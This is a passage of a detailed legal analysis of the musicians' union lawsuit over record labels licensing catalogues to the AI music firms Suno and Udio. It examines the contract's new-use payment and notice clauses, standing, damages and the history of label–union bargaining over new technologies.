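| Mobile applications | 3% of revenue | $300,000 |
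| Sampling, counting one sample from each recording | $400 for each of 10,000 recordings | $4 million |
| Article 20, counting one new record for each old one | $557.09 for each of 50,000 performances | About $27.9 million |

The Article 20 figure is nearly three times what the label would earn from the licence. Session wages work for licensing a single song but produce absurd totals for a whole catalogue, which may be why the parties chose a percentage for blanket licences in 2023. Because the range is so wide, a judge's choice of which provision is the nearest match would greatly affect the amount owed.

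### Arguing that AI is both outside the contract and inside it

The AFM has pleaded that the SRLA doesn't cover generative AI, and its lawyer conceded in July that the contract has no rate for it. Six weeks later, the union told the court that the SRLA's sampling terms supply one.

The labels could reply that if licensing recordings to Suno is sampling, the SRLA covers it, and Article 21(a) doesn't apply because it is only for purposes that the SRLA leaves out. The union would then need to claim a breach of the sampling terms, which it hasn't pleaded. If the licensing isn't sampling, the sampling rate is irrelevant.

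A single licence can permit several uses, so one possible answer is to classify each use in the deals separately. A remix mode that reuses the original sound could be sampling, while training could be a purpose outside the SRLA. This is consistent with the AFM's claim that the sampling terms price only part of the conduct. However, training, probably the larger part of the dispute, would then have no rate.

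The union can also argue in the alternative, because federal procedure allows a party to make inconsistent claims. A builder, for example, can sue for the price in a written contract and also for the fair value of the work, in case the judge finds that there was no contract. The AFM's main position is that Article 21(a) requires payment whether or not a rate exists. Its fallback is that if the clause does need a rate, the SRLA and the union's other agreements contain rates that could apply.

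The AFM raised its fallback argument about sampling in a brief opposing dismissal, but a plaintiff normally sets out alternative claims in the complaint. In *Justice v. Suno*, the plaintiffs used their opposition brief to replace a state-law claim with a different one, and the judge ruled that this was not a proper way to amend a complaint, as Loeb & Loeb explain. The AFM is in a better position because it is still suing for breach of the same contract and its complaint describes Starstruck's modes. Federal courts don't usually dismiss a case just because the complaint applies the wrong legal theory to the facts. Judge Ramos could also let the union amend again.

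The labels could change their position in the same way. If the judge finds that they owe the musicians something, their present defence would not stop them from arguing that the 2023 blanket rate limits the amount.

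## Must the labels tell the union which recordings they licensed?

Under the contract's wording, the labels probably must tell the union which recordings they licensed. Article 21(a) of the SRLA requires a label to report a new use to the union before the use begins, and Article 24 requires it to report almost every licence within 60 days. Neither article mentions a rate, so the AFM could win its claim for notice even if it loses its claim for payment. But it has sued only under Article 21, and Warner can argue that notice under that article depends on payment.

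### What the form asks for

The notice rule in Article 21(a) is a single sentence. "In order to effect such a 'new use,'" a label "must first" give the union's contracts administrator the identity of the records and their intended use, on the form in Exhibit F. In the text that the American Federation of Musicians publishes, to which Warner's July letter refers the judge, the form asks for:

- the label's name;
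- the title, artist and release date of each recording;
- the intended use, with boxes for a record, a film, a multimedia project, a commercial and "Other";
- the date of any transfer, and the name and contact details of the company receiving the rights.

A label that ticks "Other" must describe the medium and the specific project. Television has no box either, though it has its own AFM contracts, so "Other" may only cover uses that the form's designers left out. The box therefore doesn't necessarily show that the parties expected labels to report uses for which nobody had set a price.

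The form has no space for the licence fee, and a label can send a redacted copy of the licence instead. Warner could therefore comply without revealing what Suno or Udio paid, so its objection that discovery would expose sensitive terms is weak here.

The American Federation of Musicians already knew from the press releases who received the licences and roughly what for. The union says the labels have not identified the recordings, the artists, the release dates or the dates of transfer. In its letter, Warner argues that it didn't have to send the form, and doesn't claim that it did.

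### Does notice depend on a rate?

In that letter, Warner Music Group argued that the duty to give notice arises only for a new use "compensable under a separate AFM agreement that supplies a rate". It said it owed no notice because no such agreement covers AI. Any other reading, it wrote, would produce "absurd results", because labels would have to report every licensing arrangement, "covered or not".

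Warner added the words about a separate agreement and a rate. The contract has only "such a 'new use'", which refers back to the payment rule just before it. Warner reads the phrase as a use that requires payment under that rule. The grammar allows this, but the SRLA defines the term more simply elsewhere. The standard assumption agreement in Article 24 equates a new use with any purpose that the SRLA doesn't cover, and a 2011 side letter equates it with use in another medium. Neither definition mentions a rate. The side letter also treats Article 21's payments and its "reporting requirements" as separate matters.

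Universal's counsel may have helped the union slightly at the July conference by accepting Judge Ramos's summary, which called the AI licensing "that new use". If the licensing is a new use, Article 21(a) required notice before the licences took effect.

Warner has a better argument based on the reports' purpose. The union needs them mainly to collect money, and the SRLA's quarterly reports on video games, consumer products and low-fee film licences all accompany a payment. A report on a use that earns musicians nothing would seem less necessary.

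However, a label may be wrong about whether it owes anything. For example, Udio's licence may cover a phone app, and the SRLA has a 3 per cent rate for those. If labels had to report only the licences they thought required payment, the union could not check whether they were right.

The union raises a related objection in its September brief. According to Music Business Worldwide, the AFM argues that the notice duty stands on its own, and that the labels' reading would let a company escape liability by never filing the form. This doesn't quite answer Warner's July letter, in which the exemption depends on the lack of an AFM agreement, not on whether the label filed anything. The objection works better against a very literal reading of "in order to effect", under which filing the form creates a new use, so a label that never files has never made one. It is hard to believe anybody meant the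 clause to work that way.

### The wider duty in Article 24

Article 24 is a serious problem for Warner's claim of absurdity. Within 60 days of each "sale, assignment, lease, license or other transfer of title", a label must send the union and the musicians' two funds, the SPF and the MPTF, much the same information as Exhibit F requires. The rule covers any record made under an SRLA since January 1954. Reporting every licence, whether or not it calls for a payment, is therefore close to what the labels agreed to do. (The article places the form in Exhibit D, which is actually a letter about low-budget recordings. This is evidently a mistake, since Exhibit F cites Article 24.)

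The parties agreed that a label needn't report a transfer solely for use on another record if it owes the funds nothing because the recording predates 1964 or the payment period has ended. This exception fits Warner's view that reports exist to support payments, but it is narrow and wouldn't cover an AI licence. The quarterly reports for priced uses also "replace the reporting requirements set forth in paragraph 24(b)". The parties would have had no reason to replace those requirements unless paragraph 24(b) applied to licences for new uses.

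If the 60 days are counted from the public announcements, they ended in late December 2025 for Universal's deal with Udio, on 18 January 2026 for Warner's deal with Udio, and on 24 January 2026 for Warner's deal with Suno. The labels may have signed the deals before announcing them, which would make the deadlines earlier.

Article 24 lists both leases and licences, which rarely transfer title, and Exhibit F expressly covers "permission to use" a recording. Those terms would weaken any objection by the labels that a licence to train a model doesn't transfer title to anything. The labels could also cite a clause that excuses an "inadvertent failure" if they correct it promptly after the union or a fund complains, but that would be hard to reconcile with their position that they owe no notice. The AFM says they still hadn't supplied the information on 24 July, seven weeks after it sued.

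The union's amended complaint describes Exhibit F at length and asks for a declaration about information "required under the SRLA", but it accuses the labels of breaking only Article 21, not Article 24. Judge Ramos might decide that the alleged facts are enough to support a claim under Article 24, or he might let the union amend again. If he limits the union to Article 21 and accepts Warner's definition of a new use, the notice claim fails along with the payment claim.

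### Requests and audits

Two other articles give the union access to information, though neither is as useful here. Under Article 6, a label must "respond promptly to reasonable requests" about its performance of the SRLA. This duty doesn't depend on a rate, but the union has to ask first. The amended complaint alleges that the labels "refused to provide information" but doesn't describe any particular request.

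Article 15 lets the union's auditors examine a label's accounts going back four years, even after the agreement has ended, to check what the label owes the SPF and MPTF, chiefly from record sales. An AI training licence isn't obviously a record sale, so the labels could resist an audit of one. The AFM would have a better case if it could show that a licence included a use, such as a mobile app, for which the SRLA requires payments to those funds.

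### Listing a whole catalogue

Exhibit F has a few blank rows for titles and an instruction to attach more pages if necessary. A blanket licence may not list recordings. It might cover everything a label controls, in which case the union would learn almost nothing from a redacted copy. The catalogue also changes as the label releases new music and loses rights to old recordings. Some recordings in it, such as those made abroad by foreign musicians, fall outside the SRLA.

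These are real difficulties, but the labels have compiled lists of this size before. The AFM's complaint cites the filing in which Universal and Sony sought to add 61,026 recordings to their copyright suit against Suno. If Universal could compile that list for a damages claim, it can presumably compile one for the union. Warner had settled by then and took no part in the filing, but there is no obvious reason it couldn't produce a similar list.

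The SRLA already requires detailed reports on much smaller deals. If a label licenses one song to a television programme for $500, it must report the recording, the featured artist, the licensee, the nature of the use, the date and the fee. For video games, it must also report the ISRC, a standard code that identifies each recording. It would be odd if a label had to report all this for a $500 licence but nothing for a licence covering thousands of recordings.

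A label could report to the union without first working out which recordings fall under the SRLA. It could send a list of everything it licensed, and the union could match the titles to its own records. Training also requires audio files, so either the label or the AI company should be able to determine which ones were used to train a model.

### Finding the players

A completed form would show the union which recordings Warner had licensed, but still not who played on each one. The AFM reads the form's "Artist(s)" column to include everyone who "appeared or worked on" a recording, but it more likely means the billed artist, because the SRLA's reports on priced uses call for the "royalty artist" or "featured artist".

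The union needs the session reports to identify the players. The American Federation of Musicians' *Complaint* (2023) against the broadcaster NBCUniversal, under a separate television contract, explains that the union uses such reports to check whether employers are complying, and that its local branches can't bill for sessions they don't know about.

In that case the AFM could attach a list of alleged breaches with 186 numbered entries, but it hasn't identified any licensed recordings in its case against Warner and Universal. Warner objects that the complaint never alleges that "any identified musician is owed any specific sum", but the union could hardly calculate what musicians are owed without knowing what Warner licensed.

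Session reports should make it possible to trace many of the players, but not all. A song may have had a different title when the musicians recorded it, and a track recorded over several sessions may have several reports. Some sessions may have no surviving report. Article 21(a) also goes back to 1954, long before anyone kept such records on a computer.

In April 2017 the two sides set up a committee on these problems. Its agenda included a union proposal that labels supply data naming every instrumental musician on a release and the instruments they played, which suggests the labels weren't routinely doing so. The agenda also listed Universal's "session tracker system", so Universal at least may have better records of recent sessions.

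Matching the recordings to their session reports would be slow but possible. If each title took ten minutes, one clerk would need about 42 working weeks for 10,000 recordings and about five years for 61,026. Paying each player a wage would require all of this matching, but paying a percentage into the SPF's common pool would require little of it.

### Notice and credit

The AFM also complains that the labels licensed its members' work "without compensation or credit". Crediting players means naming them publicly, as an album's liner notes do, whereas a label gives notice by sending a form to the union's Hollywood office, and nobody else needs to see it. As Complete Music Update described it, the union's position is that Warner should have informed the musicians themselves, but Article 21(a) requires a label to inform the union.

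Nothing in Article 21 or Exhibit F entitles a session player to credit for a new use, and the AFM's formal request to the court doesn't include it. The parties knew how to require credit. A 2017 side letter on charity recordings provides that a project's credits must acknowledge the musicians' donation. The union is seeking credit for AI use in its contract talks. Even if it won everything it has asked the court for regarding notice, players' names might still not appear on Suno or Udio.

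### What a win on notice alone would bring

The AFM asks for a declaration that the labels broke the SRLA by withholding information. It doesn't specifically ask for an order to hand over the lists, but it asks for any further relief the judge thinks proper. The labels would find it difficult to keep withholding the information after such a declaration, and the union could return to court if they did.

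Winning money would be much harder for the union. If the labels owed the musicians nothing for AI use, the missing form cost the musicians no wages, and a court might award only a token sum. Article 21(a) sets no penalty for failing to report a licence and doesn't cancel an unreported one.

Warner also argues that the union can't sue in federal court because it has suffered no injury. Its reason is that there is no right to payment, which doesn't address the missing information. But it also cites *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), in which the Supreme Court held that a bare procedural violation of a statute, without concrete harm, is not enough to sue in federal court. The union can answer that it has suffered a practical harm, because it can't tell which members the deals affect or check whether one of the SRLA's existing rates applies.

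If the notice claim survives the motion to dismiss, its main benefit to the union may come before any judgment. Discovery, now on hold, could resume even if notice were the only issue left, and the union would ask for the lists of recordings. The judge could limit the union's access to other material, including the financial terms.

The union could also obtain information through its charge at the labour board. The NLRB docket lists the charge under section 8(a)(5) of federal labour law, which requires employers to bargain with a union in good faith. That duty comes from a statute, so it doesn't depend on what "new use" means in the SRLA. The docket doesn't describe what information the AFM requested. Since the charge also names Sony, which has no deal with Suno or Udio, the request was probably broader than those licences.

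## Can a court decide this while the two sides are bargaining?

A federal court can enforce a labour contract while the union and the employers negotiate the next one, but it can't write terms that the two sides never agreed. Warner accuses the AFM of asking Judge Ramos to do that. Whether Warner is right depends mostly on what Article 21(a) means, so the accusation adds little to the labels' main defence unless someone has to decide how much to pay the musicians.

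### Enforcing a contract and writing one

The AFM is suing under section 301, which Congress passed in 1947. Judges often have a small role in section 301 cases, because most labour contracts send disputes to an arbitrator and the judge only orders the arbitration or enforces its result. The SRLA has no arbitration procedure, so Judge Ramos has to interpret the contract himself.

In a footnote to its July letter, Warner Music Group acknowledged that the case is a "contractual interpretation matter" that comes to the court under section 301. That is hard to reconcile with its objection, on the same page, that the union wants new obligations made "out of whole cloth".

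The AFM has gone to court over its contracts before. Ross (2015), in *Warner Bros., Paramount, MGM hit with musicians guild lawsuit*, reported a federal suit in California in which the union alleged that the recording of some film scores broke its agreement with the studios. (Warner Bros., the film studio, is no longer part of the same company as Warner Music.)

Negotiating a new contract falls under a different part of labour law, which the National Labor Relations Board enforces. The board can order an employer to bargain in good faith, but the US Supreme Court limited that power in *Porter Co. v. NLRB* in 1970. The United Steelworkers had represented workers at a plant in Danville, Virginia, since 1961 and wanted the company to deduct union dues from their wages. The board concluded that the company kept refusing only to prevent any agreement, and ordered it to grant the deduction. The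 Supreme Court reversed. Justice Black wrote that the board may require the two sides to negotiate but may not compel either to accept "any substantive contractual provision".

*Porter* differs from the AFM's lawsuit because the company in Danville had never agreed to deduct dues, whereas the labels did sign Article 21(a). The cases would be similar only if the article contains no promise to pay for AI use, and then the union would lose under ordinary contract law anyway.

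The decision matters more to the union's separate charge at the labour board. If the board finds that the labels unlawfully withheld information, it can order them to supply it, but it can't order them to accept an AI rate, even if the talks fail.

### The cases Warner cites

Warner didn't cite *Porter* in its letter. It relied on four other decisions.

In *Catholic High School Association v. Culvert* (1985), Catholic schools argued that the First Amendment kept the state labour board out of their dealings with lay teachers. The federal appeals court in New York, whose rulings bind Judge Ramos, disagreed, partly because a duty to bargain leaves each side free to refuse any particular term. Warner quotes part of that reasoning, that the government "cannot compel the parties to agree on specific terms". This is the same rule as in *Porter*, but nobody in *Culvert* was suing for money due under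 a signed contract.

Warner quotes *Bartenders & Culinary Workers Union v. Howard Johnson*, a 1976 decision in which the appeals court for the western states said judges may not "impose the substantive provisions of a collective bargaining contract". That case concerned a company that had taken over a business whose previous owner had a union contract. The rule protects a company from terms it never accepted, but Atlantic and Warner Records signed the SRLA.

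The third case, *Candid Productions*, which concerned the skating union's broadcasting rights, is closer to this one on the question of price. But the union there had promised only to negotiate, whereas Article 21(a) uses the words "shall pay".

*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) is an antitrust case, not a contract or labour case. A customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon had given competitors poor access to its network. The Supreme Court declined to use antitrust law to force better access, partly because courts are "ill suited" to setting the price and terms of that access.

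However, judges in Judge Ramos's district do set prices for music. Under long-standing antitrust decrees, they set a reasonable fee when ASCAP or BMI, which license songs for public performance, can't agree on one with a broadcaster. So courts are capable of doing this. But those decrees expressly give the judges that power, and the AFM would have to show that the SRLA or general contract law does too.

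No court in the four cases refused to enforce a signed promise because the parties were negotiating a new contract. The cases support a narrower point, that Judge Ramos should be slow to invent a rate.

### The thumb on the scales

Warner wrote in its letter that the AFM had sued "in an improper attempt to place a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". AI is the main subject of the current talks, and Warner quotes the union's rally slogan, "If A.I. learns, we should earn!", in a footnote. According to Music Business Worldwide, Warner's counsel said in July that the two sides had already exchanged proposals on AI pay. If the judge set a rate, the union would get something it had not yet won in bargaining, and the labels would have to take that rate into account in the talks.

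The AFM answers that it only wants the existing contract enforced, and that continuing negotiations don't stop it from going to court for that. The union is right on the general principle. Negotiating a new contract doesn't suspend the existing one. If it did, an employer could stop paying agreed overtime each time a contract came up for renewal and tell the workers to raise it in the talks. The dates also help the AFM. The labels announced their AI deals in October and November 2025, during the SRLA's original term and months before the round of bargaining that began in March 2026. If those deals created a duty to pay, it arose before that bargaining started.

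The position is less clear after 31 July 2026, when the extension of the SRLA ended. In *Litton Financial Printing v. NLRB* (1991), the Supreme Court accepted that obligations already fixed under a contract outlive it. An employer must also keep most working terms in place while it bargains over new ones, but that duty comes from labour law rather than the old contract, and the labour board mainly enforces it. The AFM's claim is therefore safer if the new use took place when Warner licensed the recordings than if it takes place each time an AI company uses them. Suno, for example, launched its v6 models on 9 September, after the extension ended.

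Warner could cite the union's bargaining for AI pay as evidence that the SRLA doesn't already require it, but this evidence is weak. People often negotiate for a clear version of a right that the other side disputes. The next SRLA will also govern future licences, and both sides would benefit from a fixed price for those. The union is also bargaining for consent to AI use, which Article 21 doesn't offer.

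Warner is probably right that the lawsuit is partly about leverage. The union's Human Made, Human Paid campaign lists the court case and the contract talks side by side under the heading "Our Strategy". But a motive for suing isn't a defence to a breach of contract claim, and either ruling would affect the two sides' bargaining power. Universal says dismissal would clear the way for the talks. It would also leave the union negotiating with no contract claim to payment for the 2025 deals.

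### Has the union been injured?

The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. A plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Warner cited *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), in which environmental groups challenged a federal rule affecting endangered animals overseas. Two of their members hoped to return to see the animals but had no definite plans, and the Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough to give the groups standing.

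Warner argued in its letter that musicians have lost nothing because "no contract entitles AFM members to any portion of AI licensing revenues". It added that their right to seek such payments in future negotiations "remains intact".

Warner's claim that the musicians are uninjured restates the argument about Article 21(a). It assumes that the contract doesn't entitle them to payment, which is the question the lawsuit is meant to settle. By the same reasoning, anyone who denied owing a debt could have the creditor's case dismissed for lack of standing. Being refused money allegedly owed under a contract is about as concrete as an injury gets. The Supreme Court explained in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) that a court doesn't lack jurisdiction over an arguable claim just because the claim turns out to be invalid.

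The appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to a contract in *SM Kids v. Google* (2020). SM Kids said it had acquired a children's brand called Googles, along with an earlier owner's settlement agreement with Google, and sued Google for breaking that agreement. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of standing after finding that the brand had not been validly transferred. The appeals court revived the case because whether SM Kids had any rights under the agreement was a question about the merits, not standing. This wasn't a labour case, but it is a serious obstacle to Warner's argument.

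Warner also objected that the complaint described only "prospective, hypothetical revenue streams". But the American Federation of Musicians alleges in its current complaint that the labels have already received money for licensing the recordings. Since the usual Article 21(a) payment is a wage, the musicians could be owed money even if a licence had earned nothing yet.

The union also does not have to name each player at this stage. It is a party to the SRLA, and in *UAW v. Hoosier Cardinal* (1966) the Supreme Court accepted that a union can sue under section 301 for its members' unpaid vacation pay, although that union lost because it had sued too late. The AFM will eventually have to show that its members played on recordings covered by the licences.

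A win on standing would help Warner less than a win on the contract. A federal court that dismisses a case for lack of standing hasn't ruled on the claim, so the plaintiff may try again. A ruling that Article 21(a) requires no payment would end the union's main claim unless an appeals court reversed it. In its August motion, Universal concentrates on the contract.

### Pleading facts that only the labels know

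Warner bases its objection to the phrase "on information and belief" on *Citizens United v. Schneiderman* (2018), another decision of the New York appeals court. In that case, a political group challenged the state's demand for the names of charities' donors. Warner quotes the court as saying that a litigant can't "merely plop" the phrase in front of a bare conclusion and expect it to count as a fact.

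The same opinion also describes when the phrase is acceptable, and that part favours the union. A plaintiff may plead on information and belief if the defendant holds the facts, or if other facts make the belief plausible. The court took this rule from *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), in which record companies sued anonymous people for sharing music files. The companies were allowed to proceed even though they couldn't yet prove who had done what.

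The AFM can meet either half of that test for the allegations it needs most. The labels hold the licences and haven't shown them to the union. Warner and Universal also publicly announced that they had licensed recordings. Some of those recordings plausibly feature AFM members, because the labels have hired players under the union's contracts for decades.

The union's allegations about payment for past copying, and about later AI models being derived from the unlicensed ones, are weaker. But even if it lost on both, it could still argue that licensing recordings for AI is a new use. Nobody disputes its most important allegation about pay, that the labels have paid the musicians nothing for the AI licences.

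### How a court could set the damages

Warner objected in its letter that the case would make the court "set rates and terms". This is the persuasive part of its argument about bargaining. If Judge Ramos reads Article 21(a) as requiring payment for AI use, he would be enforcing the labels' own promise, but one that doesn't specify an amount.

The AFM has said little about how to arrive at a figure. It has demanded a jury, so jurors might have to choose one. It came closest to offering a method in September, when its argument about the SRLA's sampling terms suggested comparing AI with uses that already have a price.

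Comparison with the SRLA's existing terms would at least keep the judge close to what the parties agreed, but it wouldn't narrow the range much. Under those terms, a hypothetical $10 million licence could lead to a payment of $33,000 or $27.9 million, depending on which term is applied. The AFM's complaint also makes one comparison harder for the union to use. It contrasts the priced uses, which it says pay a percentage of licence revenue, with the formula in Article 21(a). If the AFM now asks for a percentage, it will be relying on the exceptions to the clause it is suing under.

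Under general contract law, a court could instead hear evidence of a reasonable rate. Damages usually aim to put the injured side where it would have been if the other had kept its promise. Courts require stronger proof that there was a loss than of its exact size. In *Contemporary Mission v. Famous Music* (1977), a group of priests who had written a rock opera sued a music company for failing to promote it. One of their records had been climbing the charts when the promotion stopped. The New York appeals court held that they could use statistics about comparable songs to estimate their lost royalties.

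That case helps with uncertain sales, but the priests already had a royalty rate in their contract. The AFM would need to prove the rate itself. It could call experts to estimate the rate the union and the labels would have agreed in late 2025. Courts use this method in patent cases when an infringer never negotiated a licence. The experts could look at what Suno and Udio paid, what singers have won for AI-generated vocals, and what it would cost to hire musicians to record training material. If the next SRLA includes an AI rate, that would be useful evidence too, though the rate may reflect concessions on other subjects.

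Federal procedure would also let the judge rule first on whether the labels broke the SRLA by not paying, and leave the amount for a later trial. That would give the parties a chance to settle the amount in their negotiations. Neither side is known to have proposed this, but it answers most of Warner's objection, because the court would enforce the duty to pay while leaving the two sides to negotiate how much.

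A declaration alone might not produce any money. The labels could accept that they owed something and then reject every figure the union proposed, and under *Porter* the labour board couldn't make them agree to one. The musicians would need the court to still be willing to set damages if the talks failed. The labels would also have a reason to agree on a figure if they knew a jury might otherwise choose it.

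## How were earlier technologies settled, and what is being bargained now?

The record companies and the musicians' union have usually settled the terms for new technologies by bargaining, though sometimes only after a strike or a lawsuit. They agreed on payments for digital transmission in 1994, before streaming was a business, and in 2015 the musicians' pension fund was suing over the money. The union now wants consent, credit and compensation for AI use written into the next Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA). Talks were due to resume on 3 November 2026, and neither side had announced a deal, a strike vote or a further extension by 6 December.

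### The recording ban of 1942

By the early 1940s, jukeboxes and radio stations were playing records in places that had once hired bands. Musicians who made records were helping to put other union members out of work. The AFM's president, James Petrillo, told members to stop recording from 1 August 1942. The record companies relied on stockpiled recordings and on singers backed by vocal groups, because singers weren't in the union. Decca gave in after about a year, and Victor and Columbia in November 1944. They agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record, and the union spent the money on free public concerts.

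A 1947 law restricted employers' payments to unions, so after a second recording ban in 1948 the royalty went to an independent trust, the MPTF. The SPF followed in 1964. In 2015, PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on employee benefits, reported that the union's lawsuit over musicians' pensions described 75 years of contracts requiring the companies to share sales revenue, which would date the first of them to about 1940.

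The ban helps the labels' case a little, because musicians had no existing right to the royalty and won it by refusing to work. But the ban is almost no help in interpreting Article 21(a), because the royalty was paid for selling records and Article 21(a) covers using a recording for other purposes.

### A rate agreed before streaming

In 1994 American copyright law gave the owner of a recording no right to charge for playing it in public. Radio stations paid songwriters but not labels or musicians. The labels wanted the right to charge for digital transmissions, and the union agreed to help them lobby Congress for it. As part of the same deal, the labels promised musicians 0.5 per cent of the money the labels collected under the new right from licences they negotiated themselves.

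Congress amended the law in 1995. Internet radio stations, whose listeners can't choose the next song, may play recordings under a licence with fixed fees, and the statute reserves 2.5 per cent of that money for session musicians. A service on which listeners pick their own songs, such as Spotify, has to negotiate with the label. Labels owed musicians 0.5 per cent of what they received under these negotiated licences, or $50,000 on $10 million.

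The American Federation of Musicians and Employers' Pension Fund, which later sued over this money, acknowledged that neither side had a firm understanding in 1994 of what the new technologies would involve. They agreed on a percentage anyway, for ten years. (The fund's complaint dates the start of the ten years to February 2006, evidently a slip for 1996.)

The labels see the 1994 deal as an example of how payment for a new technology is set, through a new agreement with its own rate. The fund itself says in its complaint that digital music "required AFM to negotiate new agreements" if musicians were to share in the revenue. If the contract had already guaranteed them a share, AFM would have had less to negotiate.

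Streaming is a poor match for AI, though, because it isn't a new use, so the players had no claim under Article 21(a). The streaming deal also helps the union somewhat, because it shows that the same industry could agree on a percentage of a business that barely existed. That makes it harder to argue that AI was too unfamiliar to price.

### The digital terms of 2006

When the ten years were nearly up, the record companies proposed keeping the 0.5 per cent rate but applying it to the wholesale price instead of their receipts, and only for ten years after a recording's release. The time limit would have excluded most of the back catalogue. The AFM refused, and the agreement the two sides reached in late 2006 kept the old terms for streams, with no time limit. It set a separate rate of 0.55 per cent of the wholesale price for downloads that stop working when a subscription ends, on recordings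 made since February 2006.

The union and the labels couldn't agree on ringbacks, the songs a caller hears in place of a ringing tone. A ringback could be treated like a permanent download, under the SRLA's terms for sales, or like a stream, under the 1994 terms. The 2006 agreement required the labels to pay under one or the other, but the parties didn't choose the streaming terms until 2012.

This small episode may be the union's best precedent, although the AFM isn't known to have cited it. For about six years the labels owed money for a use whose rate was still unsettled, which is roughly what the union says about AI. But in that case the parties had agreed in writing that payment was due, and they were choosing between two existing rates. Article 21(a) is less explicit about the duty to pay, and there may be no existing rate for AI.

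### In court over foreign streams

The 2012 agreement also sent the money from streams, temporary downloads and ringbacks to the pension fund. In January 2014 the fund's auditors began checking whether the labels were paying it. On 10 August 2015 the fund sued Atlantic, Warner Brothers Records, Universal's recording company, Sony and Hollywood Records in the same Manhattan court where the AI case is now pending, partly under section 301. It alleged that:

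- none of them had paid anything on streams outside the United States;
- only Sony appeared to have paid on temporary downloads abroad, although the companies had said that "as a general matter" they didn't dispute owing this money;
- none appeared to have paid in full on ringbacks, which the companies accepted they owed for domestic use but not for foreign use.

Most of the argument was about a few words in the 1994 agreement. Musicians were due a share of what the labels collected "as a result of" the change in copyright law, and it isn't obvious that money from a stream in Germany results from an American statute. The fund replied that the statute let the labels claim matching rights abroad under an international treaty, and that the streaming market could not have developed without it. The fund also pointed to the companies' own January 2006 draft, which defined streams as transmissions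 "in the U.S. and abroad". The final agreement kept those words.

The fund asked the court to declare that the money was due, order the labels to report their revenue, and award the unpaid contributions with interest and a further 20 per cent. Ray Hair, the AFM's president at the time, questioned whether the companies had been fair or transparent about the payments, according to PLANSPONSOR. A judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York issued a written opinion in August 2016, *Am. Federation of Musicians v. Atlantic Recording* (2016), but the case ended in a negotiated agreement.

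The AFM's current lawyers have a harder job than the pension fund's lawyers did in the 2015 case. The fund had a percentage in writing and a right to audit the labels' books, and was arguing only about which revenue counted. But that case also suggests that a negotiated rate would not end the arguments about AI. The labels and the musicians had agreed on a streaming rate two decades earlier, and it still took an audit and a lawsuit to establish that none of the foreign streaming money was reaching the fund.

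In 2015, the union brought its own case over new uses, suing Sony Music over music for the Michael Jackson film *This Is It*, among other things. Films have their own AFM contract, so that dispute could not show what happens when a recording goes to a use that no AFM contract covers.

### What musicians got in 2017

The next SRLA contained new streaming terms, conditional on the pension fund dropping its suit. According to AFM's *New Recording Agreement* (2017), a notice to members about the tentative deal, the labels would for the first time pay part of their on-demand streaming revenue into the SPF and the MPTF. They also promised substantial guaranteed annual payments to the pension fund. Wages would rise by 3 per cent in each of the contract's three years, or about 9.3 per cent altogether.

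This was a gain, because a guaranteed annual payment means the fund doesn't have to argue about which country a stream came from, and the SPF shares its money among working session players. But musicians still received the money collectively, as they had after the 1940s ban, and not as a payment for each stream.

Singers had left at least part of the old arrangement a year earlier, on 1 January 2016, when an agreement between the labels and the singers' union, SAG-AFTRA, ended one paragraph of the 1994 deal for them.

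Universal complained in a statement to Music Business Worldwide about the AI lawsuit that the AFM had gone to court during contract talks. The company said it expected to resolve any issues "through these negotiations, as we have in the past." The streaming dispute did end in negotiations, but the pension fund was already suing when the labels agreed to the new terms, and the labels got that suit dismissed as part of the deal. The pension fund's suit plausibly helped produce the agreement, though nobody has published the bargaining notes that would show how much.

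### How video games got their price

Unlike streams, video games are new uses, so how their rates were set is more relevant to Article 21(a). The only account from someone involved comes from Warner's counsel, who told Judge Ramos in July that a dispute over existing AFM agreements had ended in bargaining. He dated the resulting terms on games and foreign licences to 2009.

Warner can argue that the two sides settled past disagreements by negotiating a rate and writing it into the contract. By that reasoning, AI is at the stage games were at before 2009, and the union should wait for the talks to finish.

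The AFM draws almost the opposite lesson, arguing that the earlier dispute makes the clause less clear than the labels now say. That is a good argument against dismissal, but it does little to help the union win the case. The history of disagreement shows that the AFM has long read its contracts broadly, but the labels never had to accept that reading.

Warner's counsel called the earlier dispute "dissimilar", presumably because the AFM has conceded that it has no agreement covering AI. But the union has since argued that the SRLA's sampling terms, or the rates for streaming and film, cover part of what Suno and Udio do, and to that extent this dispute is like the earlier one.

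As part of the games settlement, the union also released the labels from its old claims in 2011. If the parties follow that pattern for AI, they will agree on a rate for future licences and the union will drop any claim over the 2025 deals, without any court having ruled on Article 21(a).

Negotiated prices can also change. SAG-AFTRA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2024) replaced singers' separate video game terms with a rate of 7 per cent, up to $5,500. On a $50,000 licence, that comes to $3,500. Five instrumentalists on the same recording would share about $1,130 under the AFM's flat payment.

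### Proposals that nobody may quote

In disputes over labour contracts, employers often argue that a union can't claim a term it once asked for and failed to get, because it would not have needed to ask if the contract already contained the term. The AFM and the labels ruled out one version of this argument in the 2023 memorandum that amended the SRLA.

The singers' 2024 agreement has the same clause. Under it, proposals that one side made and then withdrew in that round of bargaining "shall not be cited by either party as evidence" of what the contract means. The clause gives an "unachieved bargaining demand" as an example.

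If the AFM had asked in early 2023 for a fee on AI training and then dropped the demand to get a better wage increase, the labels couldn't use that against it now. Whether the AFM did this is not public. The clause also restricts the union. If the labels had proposed to exempt AI from Article 21(a) and then given up, the AFM couldn't mention the proposal, even though it would suggest that the labels feared Article 21(a) already covered AI.

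If Judge Ramos finds Article 21(a) ambiguous and looks at outside evidence of what the parties meant, the 2023 clause will keep out proposals from that year's talks. The pension fund used this sort of material in 2015, when it quoted the labels' rejected draft from 2006. The clause would not keep out notes from 1999, when, by the union's account, the parties made the bargain behind Article 21(a).

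The clause doesn't cover the current round of bargaining either, so Warner was free to tell the judge in July that the two sides had exchanged proposals on AI pay. The two sides will probably put a similar clause in the next agreement, which would protect whichever side backs down.

### The talks of 2026

On 4 February, four days after the SRLA expired, the parties agreed to extend it to 31 July, according to the Toronto branch of the American Federation of Musicians. Bargaining began in March, when musicians held the rally where they used the slogan Warner later quoted to the judge. Further sessions were due in August. The labels in the talks are Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records.

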